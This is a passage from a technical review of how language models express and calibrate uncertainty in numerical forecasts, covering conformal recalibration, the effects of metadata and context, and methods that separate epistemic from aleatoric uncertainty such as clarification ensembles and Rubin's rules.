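Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions in each group for this purpose. For each one, they divided the model's error by the width of its stated interval:

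sᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / (uᵢ − lᵢ)

where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the model's guess, and lᵢ and uᵢ the ends of its interval. They then took a value q near the top of these scores, high enough that a new score should fall below it 95% of the time. The repaired interval for a new question is ŷ ± q(u − l). After this step, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and source.

The values of q were typically between 2 and 5. By the paper's formula, the repaired interval extends q times the original width to each side of the guess, so it is typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the original, not the 2 to 5 times stated in the paper.

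The exact factors are also unreliable, because each group had at most 30 questions for calibration. With n questions, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. For 30 questions that is position 30, the largest score, so a single bad answer sets the width for the whole group. With fewer than 19 questions, the position is higher than the number of scores, and the only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinitely wide, although the paper recommends a minimum of 15.

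Epstein and colleagues used 500 calibration questions and a slightly different rule. They measured how far each true value lay outside the stated interval, then extended both ends of every new interval by a fixed amount based on those distances. This raised the coverage of the 99% intervals from 65% to about 99%. Their average score, which adds an interval's width to a heavy penalty for missing the true value, also improved by more than half.

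Building GPT-4o mini's intervals from its token probabilities requires no calibration questions. This method raised coverage to 85% for 90% intervals but only to 90% for 99% intervals.

The conformal guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the new question must come from the same mix as the calibration questions. Someone who calibrates on personality questions and then asks about blood pressure has no guarantee. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all questions, so coverage can still be poor on the hard ones, as with the single width for correlations.

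Widening an interval also doesn't correct a guess that is too high or too low. Suppose a model puts the share of Americans with some condition at 18%, with an interval of 14% to 22%, and q is 2.5. The widened interval runs from 0 to 38%. If the true figure is 40.3%, the interval still misses it, and about half of the added width is on the wrong side of the guess. The models in the Zagreb study usually guessed too low on health questions, so raising their guesses first would probably have allowed narrower intervals.

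Zou and Liu tested a repair that keeps the model's guesses as the centre of the prior but ignores its stated standard deviations. It instead picks the width that makes the observed rows of the new dataset most probable. When they fed it badly wrong guesses, it cut the damage to predictions to about a quarter of what it was without the repair. With 20 rows, though, its 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset.

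None of these repairs shows why the intervals were too narrow. A model's errors could have the same standard deviation, 10 percentage points, on two sets of survey questions for different reasons. In the first set, every survey has 5,000 respondents, and the errors arise because the model knows little about the populations. In the second, the model knows every population figure exactly, but each survey has only 25 respondents, so the results vary around those figures with a standard deviation of 10 points. Conformal prediction gives intervals of about ±20 points in both cases, with correct coverage. A better description of the populations could narrow the intervals only in the first set.

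## Do models respond to metadata as they should?

A better description of a population can narrow a forecast only if the model uses it properly. The variance derivation assumed a forecaster that updates by Bayes' rule, which a language model may not do. In the reversed-context test, GPT-4o flipped the sign of nearly every correlation when the description implied a reversal, so descriptions do move the centre of a forecast. That test couldn't show whether they also change its width, or whether a model can ignore an irrelevant description.

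### What a sound response requires

Relevant metadata should improve a model's prediction and usually make it narrower than it would be without that metadata, while irrelevant metadata should leave it unchanged. *LLM Microscope* (2025) sets similar expectations for factual answers, where correct context should raise a model's confidence more than incorrect context does, and irrelevant context should hardly raise it.

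Relevant metadata usually reduces uncertainty about the true correlation, but surprising metadata can increase it. In the rain shadow example, a correct note on the terrain raised the standard deviation for the true correlation from 0.25 to 0.40. A note about the file format should leave the standard deviation at 0.25.

Metadata can also be wrong. If one terrain note in ten was misfiled from another table, the note "ordinary terrain" should reduce the standard deviation to 0.13 rather than 0.10, because a misfiled note carries no information about these stations.

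A model's forecasts with and without metadata must also be consistent. Suppose a model forecasts a correlation of 0.7 for the United States and 0.6 for Germany, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and considers the two countries equally likely. If it isn't told the country, it should forecast 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.07. A model that instead answers 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05 is forecasting as if the table were American. Anyone can check this without knowing the true correlation by asking for a forecast for each country and then one with no country given.

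### A country label drawn at random

*Signal or Spurious Cue?* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested relevant and irrelevant metadata side by side, using survey responses from China, France, Great Britain, Italy, Jordan and the United States. Models had to predict the answers of individuals rather than populations. Each prompt gave a model ten answers from one anonymous respondent and asked for the probabilities of that person's other answers, such as whether they had signed a petition or would object to drug addicts as neighbours.

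Lyu and colleagues tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave each model four versions of every prompt.

| Country information in the prompt | Sound response |
|---|---|
| None | Rely on the ten answers |
| The country where the survey took place, identified as such | Use it |
| A country drawn at random, with no explanation of how it was chosen | Give it little weight, or none |
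| The same random country, with a statement that the draw was random and unrelated to the respondent | Ignore it |

They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, or Brier loss:

L = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the model gave to option k, and yₖ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. The loss runs from 0 for a certain and correct forecast to 2 for a certain and wrong one. A forecast of 70% yes and 30% no scores 0.18 if the answer was yes and 0.98 if it was no, while a 50/50 forecast scores 0.5 either way.

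Adding the true country cut the average loss by 0.040 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.056), and all five models improved. However, Lyu and colleagues had picked the seven scored questions because a simple statistical model predicted them better when it knew the country. The result shows that language models can use the country on questions where it matters, but we can't expect the same gain on survey questions in general. Half of the gain also came from one question about unwanted neighbours, and without that question the reduction was 0.022.

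The test with random labels measured how far a forecast moved towards the country on the label. Each country's typical answers came from a separate set of respondents, and the difference between those answers and the six-country average set the direction and unit of the scale. If 60% of people in the labelled country have signed a petition, against an average of 40%, a shift of 1 means that the label raised the forecast by 20 points, and a shift of 0 means that it had no effect in that direction.

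The average shift was 0.214, which in this example would raise a forecast of 40% to 44.3%. The shift was 0.214 both when the label's origin was left unexplained and when the model was told that the label was random. The difference was 0.0003, with an interval of −0.016 to 0.017.

A forecaster could justify shifting a prediction somewhat when the origin is unexplained, since a survey record usually includes a country for a reason. The disclaimer removes that justification, but it made no detectable difference to the shift. With the disclaimer, the shift ranged from 0.093 for DeepSeek to 0.363 for Gemini. Lyu and colleagues defined the shift only for random labels, so we can't compare it with the effect of a label there was reason to trust.

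These figures come from a panel of 72 respondents, 12 per country, who received the same corrected wording for all seven questions. An older panel had 504 other respondents, but faulty wording spoiled the forecasts for five of the questions. The researchers reran those five for only 72 of the 504 and kept all 504 for the other two. In this mixed panel, the shift was 0.261 without the disclaimer and 0.218 with it. These estimates are much less precise, and the interval for the first runs from −0.129 to 0.785. The true country cut the loss by 0.027.

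The random labels raised the loss by only 0.010 to 0.014 across both panels, and the increase was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the mixed panel. This is what one would expect if the labels shifted the forecasts slightly. If a label moves a yes-or-no forecast by δ in a direction unrelated to the truth, the expected loss rises by 2δ², so a move of 4 points adds 0.003 and a move of 20 points adds 0.08. Qwen was the exception. The random label with a disclaimer raised its loss by 0.047, more than the 0.027 by which the true country lowered it.

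Other changes that should not have mattered also moved the forecasts. When Lyu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, an average of 12 percentage points of probability moved between options. Changing the other questions in the same prompt had about the same effect. Repeating an identical prompt moved only 4 points, so decoding randomness explains less than half of these shifts.

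### When numbers contradict the description

Misleading metadata seems to reduce accuracy less when the prompt also contains data that contradict it. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models predict values in 20 scientific datasets, usually from a few example rows. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

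With five example rows, correct column names raised the median R² by 0.34 over the same rows without names. Wrong names had little effect. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns reduced the gain to 0.05, and names from an unrelated field lowered R² by 0.06.

A second experiment tested how models weigh column names against the numbers in the examples. One task was to predict how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. The researchers supplied examples in which the two had swapped roles. On a scale from 1 (predictions follow the names) to −1 (predictions follow the swapped roles), the median score over 12 tasks after five such examples was −0.86 with neutral column labels and −0.24 with the real names. For four of the five models, the pattern was consistent with a Bayesian forecaster whose prior comes from the names. The weight of that prior varied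 between tasks, though, and for the shear strength of soil, the models' predictions followed the names even when every example contradicted them.

The same logic can be used to calculate how much a description should be worth if it might be wrong. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) did this in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* for a model that has to infer five regression coefficients, each with a prior standard deviation of about 3.2. A description that gives every coefficient to within about 0.1 is worth 106 examples if it is certain to be about the right task, but fewer than five if there is a 10% chance that it is about another task.

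The drop is so steep because a forecaster without examples cannot check the description, so the best it can do is hedge by multiplying the described coefficients by 0.9. Its expected squared error is then 9.5, compared with 0.05 when the description is certain and 50 when there is no description. After 100 examples, the forecaster can usually tell whether the description fits, and the doubtful description helps as much as another 84 examples would.

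Nguyen and colleagues then stated in the prompt how precise and reliable the description was, and compared language models with the ideal forecaster. Without reasoning, every model made far too little use of a very precise description. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal, and the three tested with doubtful descriptions relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it. Lyu and colleagues switched off explicit reasoning wherever they could when they tested the country labels. A model that reasons about the disclaimer may well discount the label, but they didn't test that.

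### Removing the context

A model's uncertainty should grow when it loses relevant information. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) takes this criterion from *multiple imputation*, in which statisticians fill in missing data several times and use the differences between the versions to measure how much uncertainty the missing data adds.

The experiment used 400 factual questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times in each of five conditions: with the whole passage, the first half, the first 30%, the first 10% and no passage. van Buuren measured *agreement*, the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, and entropy, which also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. If five answers match and the other five all differ from each other, agreement is 0.5 and entropy is 1.50 nats. If the answers split evenly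 between two alternatives, agreement is also 0.5 but entropy is 0.69 nats.

The model's entropy rose steadily as the passage got shorter, and was about 80% lower with the full passage than with none. Agreement fell much more slowly than accuracy. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy without it was 0.05 but agreement was still 0.52, about ten times too high as an estimate of the probability of being right.

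Agreement did respond to the missing text, though, falling from 1.00 to 0.52. Its main fault is that it was still far too high. It started at 1.00 because the subset includes only questions with almost no entropy when the model had the full passage, which means that all ten answers matched. The subset also includes only questions whose entropy without the passage was at least 0.5, so entropy was bound to look responsive. On all 400 questions, entropy still predicted accuracy better than agreement did, but not very well. With half the passage, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for agreement.

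Neither measure can detect a model that is consistently wrong. For 41 of the 400 questions, GPT-4o mini was always right with the passage and always wrong without it, and its wrong answers showed essentially no spread. One of these questions was what "AFC" stands for. The passage was about the Super Bowl, so the expected answer was American Football Conference. Without the passage, the model kept answering Asian Football Confederation.

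That answer is correct for a different sport. The model lacked the context to tell which AFC the question referred to, and it defaulted to one meaning instead of spreading its answers over both.

### From factual questions to statistics

The silent default is the part of this result most likely to apply when models predict statistics. A model that doesn't know whether a table comes from the United States or Germany could assume the United States every time and answer 0.7 with no scatter, so its uncertainty would look smallest where the metadata was missing.

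The entropy result applies less well to metadata. Van Buuren's passages contain the answer, so a good reader of the full passage has no uncertainty left, but metadata rarely contains the statistic. Even if metadata revealed the true correlation exactly, r computed from a table of 100 stations would still have a standard error of 0.058, so a sound forecast of r should never reach zero entropy.

Entropy also treats any two different answers as equally far apart. For a correlation, 0.65 is practically the same answer as 0.66 and the opposite of −0.65, so the standard deviation would be a better measure.

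GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model, and the prompt limited it to answers of one to three words, so it couldn't explain that something was missing. Allowing models to decline doesn't necessarily help. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of medical questions with missing information, models tended to choose an ordinary answer even when "insufficient information" was among the options. More encouragingly, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* describes most of the replies it had to discard as requests for clarification or more information, which is a good response when a model doesn't know, for example, which country a table comes from.

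### Labelled data and descriptions

Besides metadata, a prompt can include some of the data itself. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, between 30 and 1,000 molecules with measured values of a property. The models then predicted the same property for new molecules and stated a standard deviation. The prompt defined the standard deviation as the distance from the prediction within which the measured value should fall about 68% of the time.

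More examples made the predictions better. On the three datasets that the models showed no sign of having memorised, the typical error fell by 8% to 37% between the smallest and the largest set of examples. But the stated standard deviations didn't become a better guide to which predictions were bad. Their rank correlation with the size of the errors mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, however many examples the model had.

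A correlation of 0.4 may be close to the best possible, because the value for a molecule with a wide distribution can still fall near the prediction by chance. If the true standard deviations typically differ by a factor of about 1.6, even a forecaster that knew each of them exactly would reach only about 0.4. Standard statistical methods did no better on the same molecules.

The models stated larger standard deviations for molecules that were unlike any of the examples, which is the right kind of response to missing information. If anything, they responded too strongly to similarity. With 30 examples, the rank correlation with similarity was −0.56 for the stated standard deviation but only −0.21 for the actual error. The analysis of the three clean datasets compares rankings, not sizes, so it can't show whether the stated standard deviations shrank as the errors did.

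All of these prompts named the property, so the study can't show what the description contributed. Much of the same team had varied the description in an earlier paper, *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026). They hid the name of the property, then disguised the molecules' chemical notation as well. With 1,000 examples and full information, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water) correlated at 0.72 with the measurements. With everything hidden, the correlation was 0.35. For solubility, it fell only from 0.96 to 0.92, because the examples were enough to learn from.

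Descriptions sometimes made the predictions worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the energy needed to break molecules into atoms with a correlation of 0.06 when given all the information and 0.44 without any of the chemical context. The researchers suspect that the name prompted wrong beliefs, which interfered with the model's use of the examples. In 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, predictions were also less accurate with 60 examples than with none, though 1,000 examples mostly reversed the loss.

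So labelled data improves the centre of a forecast fairly reliably once there is enough of it. A description can improve the centre a lot at first, barely change it or make it worse. The earlier study didn't elicit uncertainties, so neither study shows how a description changes the width of a model's stated uncertainty.

### Metadata that the model has but doesn't use

A prompt can contain the word "Germany" and the model can still answer as if it didn't. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, give an account of how this failure produces epistemic uncertainty. They compare a model's probabilities P for the next token with the probabilities P* of an ideal model, and define total uncertainty as

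−Σ P* ln P = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

They call H(P*), the entropy of the ideal model's answers, aleatoric uncertainty. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is what they call epistemic uncertainty. It measures how far the actual model's probabilities are from the ideal ones, and is zero only if the two are identical.

In the two-country example, suppose the ideal forecast after reading "Germany" centres on 0.6, while the actual model ignores the word and centres on 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. Applying the formula to the whole forecast gives an epistemic term of 0.1²/(2 × 0.1²), or 0.5 nats. The model's standard deviation of 0.10 does not reflect this term.

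The ideal model is unknown, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it with the same network given a perfect prompt. They prove the epistemic term can't exceed a constant times the distance between the two networks' internal states just before the output. They then assume this distance comes mainly from three features: whether the model relies on the supplied text or on what it learned in training, how well it understands the text, and whether it answers honestly.

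They found the first feature by running the model with the instruction "look at the context" and again with "use your own knowledge", and recording how its internal activity differed. They found the other two in a similar way and used 256 labelled answers to weight all three. They tested the combined score on questions about documents, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It usually ranked first or second among about a dozen methods at separating right answers from wrong ones.

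This supports the idea that poor use of context is a detectable cause of error. It supports the mathematics less strongly, because the researchers fitted the weights to correct and incorrect answers, and a score fitted that way could work even if the bound were irrelevant. On its own, reliance on context also predicted errors inconsistently. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about long stories, using it to choose which answers to discard worked worse than discarding answers at random.

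Their "epistemic" uncertainty covers only the misuse of metadata that the model has, not all missing knowledge of the parameter. If the ideal model cannot determine the German correlation exactly, even with everything in the prompt, the remaining uncertainty belongs to H(P*), and they would call it aleatoric. The same applies to uncertainty about the country when the prompt doesn't give it, because the ideal model doesn't have that information either.

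### No direct test of interval width

No published experiment appears to test how changing the variable definitions, dates or sample sizes in a prompt for a numerical estimate affects the width of the stated interval. The nearest evidence is from Zou and Liu. When they removed all the column names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wide default prior every time, which is reasonable given no information about the columns. But this is an extreme case, and it is far easier to recognise that "feature_1" is uninformative than to notice that a definition of precipitation leaves out snow.

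Work on time-series forecasting comes close to testing this, because it gives models background text and scores whole distributions. In *Dr-CiK* (2026), the correct background information roughly halved the forecasts' CRPS, the error score that Renda and colleagues used. Unfiltered evidence gathered by an AI research agent brought no measurable gain over no context, which fits the earlier finding that web search mostly failed to improve models' estimates. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts made with the series' own context, with no context and with another series' context. Models did significantly better with the series' own context, at least for contexts that had already passed a test of usefulness.

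CRPS combines accuracy and width, so a better score doesn't show which of them changed. If a calibrated forecaster has bell-shaped errors, its score halves when its errors and its stated width both halve. The score also halves when the errors shrink by 65% and the stated width stays the same. In that second case, the forecaster has used the context to become more accurate, but its stated width doesn't reflect the improvement.

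Models have the means to respond to metadata, because their token probabilities can narrow by about the right amount as context accumulates. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions as they were given more of a book. Between 16 tokens and about 100 kilobytes of preceding text, the entropy fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token, and the models' actual loss stayed within 4% of it. However, a standard deviation that a model writes down may not narrow in the same way.

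A direct test would change one piece of metadata at a time and ask the model separately about the population and the table. For the weather stations, a sound forecaster whose prior for ρ is centred on 0.65 would answer as follows.

| Prompt | 95% interval for ρ | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|
| 100 stations, with a definition of precipitation | 0.45–0.85 | 0.42–0.88 |
| Same, with a different catalogue number | 0.45–0.85 | 0.42–0.88 |
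| Same, but 10,000 stations | 0.45–0.85 | 0.45–0.85 |
| 100 stations, no definition (the standard deviation for ρ rises from 0.10 to 0.15) | 0.36–0.94 | 0.33–0.97 |

The catalogue number is included because language models are prone to *anchoring*, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards itself. According to earlier work summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models with low confidence are susceptible even when they are accurate. A row count or a year could also act as an anchor, so the interval might change for reasons unrelated to what the number means. If changing the catalogue number from 100 to 10,000 narrows the interval for r as much as the same change to the row count does, the model isn't responding to sample size.

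## Can repeated sampling of a model separate the two uncertainties?

Asking a model for separate intervals for ρ and r relies on the model to describe its own uncertainty. Several research groups have instead tried to infer the two uncertainties from how a model's answers vary. Repeating an identical prompt isn't enough, because it reveals only one distribution of answers, and the same distribution can come from chance or from the model's lack of knowledge. Something has to change between runs, and that choice determines which uncertainty the method measures.

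### Splitting entropy

Most of these methods use a relative of the law of total variance, with entropy in place of variance:

H[p(Y)] = E[H[p(Y | θ)]] + I(Y; θ)

p(Y | θ) is the forecast for a given value of θ, and p(Y) is the average of those forecasts over the possible values of θ. The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains once θ is fixed. I(Y; θ) is the *mutual information*, the amount by which learning θ would reduce the entropy of Y on average. It is zero if every θ gives the same forecast, and it grows as the forecasts differ more.

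Suppose a model is asked whether the correlation r in a table of 100 stations will exceed 0.65, and the true correlation is 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany. The probability is then 84% for an American table and 22% for a German one. A model that assigns the two countries equal probability should answer 53%, which has an entropy of 1.00 bits. The average entropy once the country is known is 0.70 bits, so the mutual information between the country and the outcome is 0.30 bits. Random variation in which stations are sampled therefore accounts for 70% of the uncertainty, and not knowing the country accounts for 30%.

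Another model might put all its probability on the true correlation, 0.654. It should also answer 53%, but all 1.00 bits of its uncertainty would come from sampling. If each model answered yes or no 1,000 times with these probabilities, the two sets of answers would look the same. To tell the models apart, we would have to give them some context, such as the country. The first model should then move to 84% or 22%, depending on the country, while the second should stay at 53%.

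### What has to vary

In the classical version of the split, θ stands for the weights of a neural network. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points (*deep ensembles*) and treat disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. Training a large language model several times is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for other things to vary.

| What changes between runs | What disagreement between runs measures |
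|---|---|
| Only the random choice of tokens | Total spread, with no split |
| The network | What training left undetermined |
| The worked examples in the prompt | Sensitivity to those examples |
| The assumed context | The effect of missing context |

Papers also label these measurements differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) links aleatoric uncertainty to the examples in the prompt, and epistemic uncertainty to the model's parameters and configuration. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider the two categories insufficient for language models. They sort methods by whether the uncertainty arises in the input, the reasoning, the parameters or the prediction, and count an ambiguous input as aleatoric.

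For a predicted statistic, the assumed context is the most useful thing to vary. An ensemble of networks could miss uncertainty about that context. If every network had learned from similar text to treat unlabelled tables as American, they would all forecast 0.7, and the mutual information would be zero even though the country was unknown.

### Clarifying the question

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) varies the context. Given an ambiguous question such as "Who is the president of this country?", a language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US". The same model or another one answers each clarified version. The entropy formula then applies with the clarification C as θ. The mutual information between the answer and C measures how much the answer depends on what the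 user meant.

They tested whether this number could be used to detect ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions that people have marked as ambiguous or clear. One of its questions asks for the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each version ten times. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, an ambiguous question scored higher than a clear one 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the total entropy of the answers as the score, the figure was 55%.

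Varying the worked examples in the prompt also failed to separate the two uncertainties. Hou and colleagues tried this with five sets of examples, as a less computationally demanding substitute for deep ensembles. The part of the entropy that should have reflected ambiguity averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

Their labels are the opposite of the ones that suit a predicted statistic. They call disagreement between clarifications *aleatoric*, because no amount of training could tell a model which country a user has in mind. But when a model predicts a correlation, not knowing the country is missing knowledge about ρ, and one word in the prompt would remove it. That makes it epistemic. (The wider dispute over definitions has the same origin, since people disagree about what counts as reducible.)

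Hou and colleagues also reverse the label of the remaining term, the average entropy after clarification. They treat it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty because they assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they note that this departs from the traditional definition. In the two-country example, they would call the 0.30 bits from the unknown country aleatoric and the 0.70 bits from sampling epistemic.

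The swap matters if somebody acts on the labels. Hou and colleagues advise users to supply more knowledge when epistemic uncertainty is high, and to make the question more specific when aleatoric uncertainty is high. A user who followed this advice for the weather table would try to reduce the 0.70 bits by teaching the model more about rainfall, but that can't reduce sampling variability. The method's arithmetic is still correct, and we can use it for metadata by swapping the labels back.

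### Filling in the metadata with Rubin's rules

Statisticians have a procedure of this kind for numerical estimates. After multiple imputation, the method that inspired van Buuren's experiment with shortened passages, they use Donald Rubin's formulas to combine the estimates from the completed datasets. We can do the same with missing metadata if a model lists plausible completions and estimates the statistic for each one.

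With m completions, let qⱼ be the estimate for completion j and sⱼ its standard error. The formulas are

W = (1/m) Σ sⱼ²

B = Σ (qⱼ − q̄)² / (m − 1)

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where q̄ is the average estimate. W is the *within-variance*, the uncertainty that would remain if the metadata were known. B is the *between-variance*, which measures how much the estimates depend on the metadata. T is the total. The extra B/m allows for the fact that an average of only a few completions is itself imprecise.

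Suppose a table omits the region its stations are in. The model names five plausible regions and gives correlations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is 0.3, and the within-variance is 0.1², or 0.01. The squared distances from the average are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.10. Dividing by 4 gives a between-variance of 0.025.

The total variance is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.025 = 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2. Missing context contributes 0.03 of the variance, or three quarters, although 0.005 of that is the allowance for using only five completions. If we knew the region, we could expect the standard deviation to fall to about 0.1.

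Because five completions give only a rough estimate of the between-variance, Rubin's rules set the 95% interval at about ±2.36 standard deviations here, instead of ±1.96. The interval runs from −0.17 to 0.77 rather than from −0.09 to 0.69.

The epistemic share is three quarters only if the standard error of 0.1 describes sampling variability alone. The model may still be unsure of ρ within one region, and if its 0.1 includes some of that uncertainty, the within-variance mixes both kinds and the epistemic share is larger than three quarters. GPT-4o seemed to write 0.1 by default, so it would be safer to calculate the standard error from the number of rows and ask the model separately about its remaining uncertainty. For 10,000 rows, the standard error is at most about 0.01. The total standard deviation would then be 0.17, nearly all of it from the missing region.

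### Too few completions

The procedure fails if the model's completions are too similar. Suppose every completion specifies the same region in slightly different words, and the model gives 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32. The between-variance drops to 0.0002 and the total standard deviation to 0.10. Missing context now seems to account for only 2% of the variance, though the model has no more information about the region than before. The factor 1 + 1/m doesn't correct this, because it applies only when the completions are random draws from all the plausible ones.

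When Hou and colleagues replaced GPT-4's clarifications with those supplied by the AmbigQA dataset, the success rate at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones rose from 72% to 90%. The average disagreement for ambiguous questions rose from 0.67 to 1.52, so GPT-4's clarifications had captured less than half of it. They attribute the gap partly to the questions, because many of the ambiguities become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two.

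They also built a set of instructions with obvious ambiguities, where the success rate was 81% with generated clarifications and 97% with the supplied ones. Missing metadata probably also ranges from obvious to subtle. Almost any model could guess that the country of a weather table matters, but it might miss the question of whether the rain gauges catch snow.

Listing every possibility can cause the opposite error, because Rubin's rules give each completion equal weight, so a list that includes far-fetched regions will exaggerate the uncertainty. If the region with a correlation of 0.3 has a probability of 60% and the other four have 10% each, the variance between regions is 0.01, compared with 0.02 when all five are equally likely. (These figures divide by the total weight, so the second is slightly below the 0.025 above.) The model therefore has to assign sensible probabilities to its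 completions as well as generate them.

### Showing the model a possible answer

Another group of methods tests whether a hint changes the model's answer. These methods suit statistics because two tables sampled from the same population share ρ but have independent sampling errors. Seeing the r from one table should therefore change the model's forecast of the r in another if the model is uncertain about ρ, but not otherwise.

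In the altitude example, the prior for ρ centres on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the standard error for 100 stations is 0.058. Suppose we show a sound forecaster another table of 100 stations, with r = 0.85. It should move its forecast about 75% of the way from 0.65 to 0.85, because 75% is the epistemic share of the variance, 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.058²). So in principle we can measure the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by how far the forecast moves.

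Yadkori and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea for factual questions in a method called *iterative prompting*. They tell the model that some answer is possible and then repeat the question. If the suggestion makes that answer much more probable, the method counts the uncertainty as epistemic. The method relies on a model that has learned the subject being less likely to change its answer after seeing a wrong one, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

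The method's weakness is that a model can follow a suggestion for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models behave when the prompt conflicts with what they learned in training. Results from Lyu and colleagues support this criticism, since their random country labels moved forecasts by the same amount whether or not the prompt said the labels were random. Under this method, a model would appear to know nothing if it copied any number it saw, and to know everything if it ignored the prompt.

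Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried two approaches that work on ordinary text. Anyone who knows the lake can be nearly certain of the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. Nobody knows the true probabilities of words in ordinary text, so they used a larger model's predictions instead. Where a small model's prediction of the next token was uncertain and the large model's was confident, they counted the uncertainty as epistemic. Where both predictions were uncertain, they called it "aleatoric-like".

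One approach was to train a *probe*, a simple program that reads the small model's internal activity, to predict whether the large model would be confident. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles ranked a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric-like one 93% to 94% of the time for LLaMA 7B, and about 80% on computer code. These tests left out borderline tokens. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, the share of tokens classified correctly fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

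Their *in-context learning test* needs no training. It completes a copy of the text with one of the small model's likely next tokens and places that copy before the original text. The test repeats this for several candidate tokens and records the lowest resulting entropy of the model's next-token prediction. If one completed copy is enough to make the model confident, the test classifies the uncertainty as epistemic.

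To see whether a network could learn this behaviour, Ahdritz and colleagues trained a small one on invented questions whose answers were either fixed or redrawn at random each time. The network learned to copy an answer from its prompt when the question's answer was fixed and to ignore it when the answer was random. The results were weaker on real text. The test ranked tokens correctly 68% to 71% of the time for LLaMA 7B, compared with 52% to 56% for the model's entropy alone. For the Pythia models, it did little better than guessing.

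Neither approach would correctly classify uncertainty caused by missing metadata. A larger model is a good proxy for what the small one could have learned, but it can't supply information the user left out. If a prompt doesn't name the country, the large model lacks that information too, so both models' predictions will be uncertain and the uncertainty will count as aleatoric-like.

### Imagined data

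*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the statistical definition. The prompt contains some data points, and the model predicts the outcome at a new one. The method also has the model predict possible outcomes at an extra point. It adds these to the prompt one at a time and measures how uncertain the model then is about the outcome at the new point.

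For a numerical prediction Y and an imagined outcome U, the calculation is

Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | U)]

This is how much the imagined outcome reduces the variance on average. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, the reduction can't exceed the epistemic variance, because U can help only by giving information about θ. The method therefore gives a lower limit for the epistemic part and an upper limit for the aleatoric part. It tries several extra points and keeps the one that leaves the least uncertainty.

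To save computation, Jayasekera and colleagues add only one imagined point at a time, which can make the limit very loose. When the distributions are bell curves, an imagined observation of the same kind as the target reveals a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the epistemic variance, where τ is the standard deviation for the parameter and σ is the spread of a single observation. For the r of a 100-station table, the fraction is again 75%. For the rain at one station, with τ = 50 mm and σ = 300 mm, it is less than 3%, so the method would attribute nearly all of the uncertainty about the national average to chance.

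Their experiments on synthetic data gave sensible results. With Qwen2.5-14B and 15 data points, epistemic uncertainty was smallest near the points and increased with distance from them. It shrank as they added data. Aleatoric uncertainty was larger where the data were noisier.

In practical tests where the model had to recognise questions from an unfamiliar dataset, epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but worse than guessing in three of the six.

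The theory also requires that the order of the data doesn't matter, but order affects language models' predictions. Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples, average the predictions and discard imagined points that shift the original forecast too much. They describe the result as only approximately Bayesian. Another problem arises when the model has only two column names, because the imagined data come from the same model. If the model would never imagine a German table, the calculation can't reveal that the model doesn't know which country the data come from.

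### When several answers are correct

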